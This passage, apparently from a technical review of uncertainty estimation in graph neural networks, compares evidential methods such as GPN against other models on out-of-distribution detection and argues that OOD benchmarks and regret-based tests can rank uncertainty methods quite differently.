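| GPN | 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 64.2 |
| GPN with a penalty on evidence | 77.1 / 85.7 | 57.9 / 61.5 | 56.9 / 62.1 |
| LOP-GPN | 78.1 / 65.1 | 44.6 / 68.9 | 58.8 / 76.7 |
| Zhao's model (S-BGCN-T-K) | 61.1 / 50.7 | 67.7 / 30.8 | 0.6 / 100.0 |

The aleatoric score was better than the epistemic score for withheld classes in six of the nine models, and for coin-flip features in five. The epistemic score was better in all nine for normally distributed features, the least realistic of the three shifts. GPN and its penalised versions were the only models whose epistemic score was better in every test. Bootstrap ensembles, whose uncertainty did fall with more data, were worse than GPN at detecting PubMed's withheld classes. Their epistemic AUROCs were between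 56.8% and 65.7%, though distortion from resampling may partly explain this.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* why we should expect such mismatches. The best possible OOD score at an input $x$ is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how common the input is in unfamiliar data and in familiar data. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart. The ratio does not depend on labels, on the classifier's errors or on how much training data there was.

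Mutual information instead estimates regret, which is a classifier's extra loss compared with predicting the true class probabilities. Suppose a common kind of paper belongs to either of two topics with equal probability, but the classifier gives one of them 90%. The regret under log loss is 0.51, although the paper looks entirely familiar. If the true and predicted probabilities are both 90% for a rare kind of paper, the regret is zero, but that paper may still be the first that an OOD detector should flag.

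Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues estimated them from image datasets in which many people labelled each picture. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, they ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected OOD images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Two runs of the regret test correlated at 0.93, so noise does not explain the disagreement. The rankings agreed more on a dataset of faces with age estimates, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

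Rejecting uncertain predictions was a much better guide to regret. Its ranking of the methods correlated with the regret ranking at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, but at only 0.25 on one other dataset. The two rankings agree when most of the loss is reducible, because the predictions with the highest total loss then also have the highest regret. Accuracy-rejection curves on graphs may therefore be a better guide to epistemic uncertainty than OOD benchmarks, but nobody has tested this. The standard citation graphs have only one label per paper, which rules out the regret test. The synthetic graphs of Meneghini and colleagues would allow it, because their true class probabilities follow from the model.

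### What a ranking is good for

Jürgens and colleagues, who are among the critics of evidential methods, also offer the main defence of them. OOD detection needs only the order of the scores, so a model can detect unfamiliar inputs well even if its counts have no meaning as quantities. They suggest that such scores may work as estimates of training-data density around an input. GPN's feature evidence is such an estimate by construction. The optimum derived above fixes the evidence of familiar nodes only, and the density model can still give an unfamiliar node far less evidence.

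Shen and colleagues interpret the same facts less favourably, regarding evidential models as energy-based OOD detectors with a Dirichlet distribution added on top. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, smaller values of $\lambda$ generally improved detection. This fits their interpretation, because a smaller $\lambda$ sets a higher target for familiar inputs and leaves more room below it. Evidential methods can also rank inputs poorly. In *probly*'s tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, PostNet and another evidential method were among the worst OOD detectors.

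A reviewer who can check 100 papers a day needs only a ranking of the papers by count. A fixed threshold is riskier because retraining with a different $\lambda$ can move every count past it. The counts are also little help in deciding whether to pay for more labels. GPN's average uncertainty on the synthetic graphs was about the same with 25 labels as with 500, so it did not show any benefit from the additional labels.

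The growth test only measures uncertainty about nodes from the same source as the training data, whereas a warning about distribution shift concerns nodes from elsewhere. A model could pass the test and still be confident about a new field if all its members make the same mistake there. The synthetic graphs are also far denser than the usual benchmarks. On the exponential-decay model, the average number of links per node grew from about 62 to 1,245, compared with 5.5 in CoraML. Standard citation datasets cannot show whether the result carries over, because the process that generated them is unknown, so nobody can draw a larger graph from it. Meneghini and colleagues propose building benchmarks from real graphs that grow over time.
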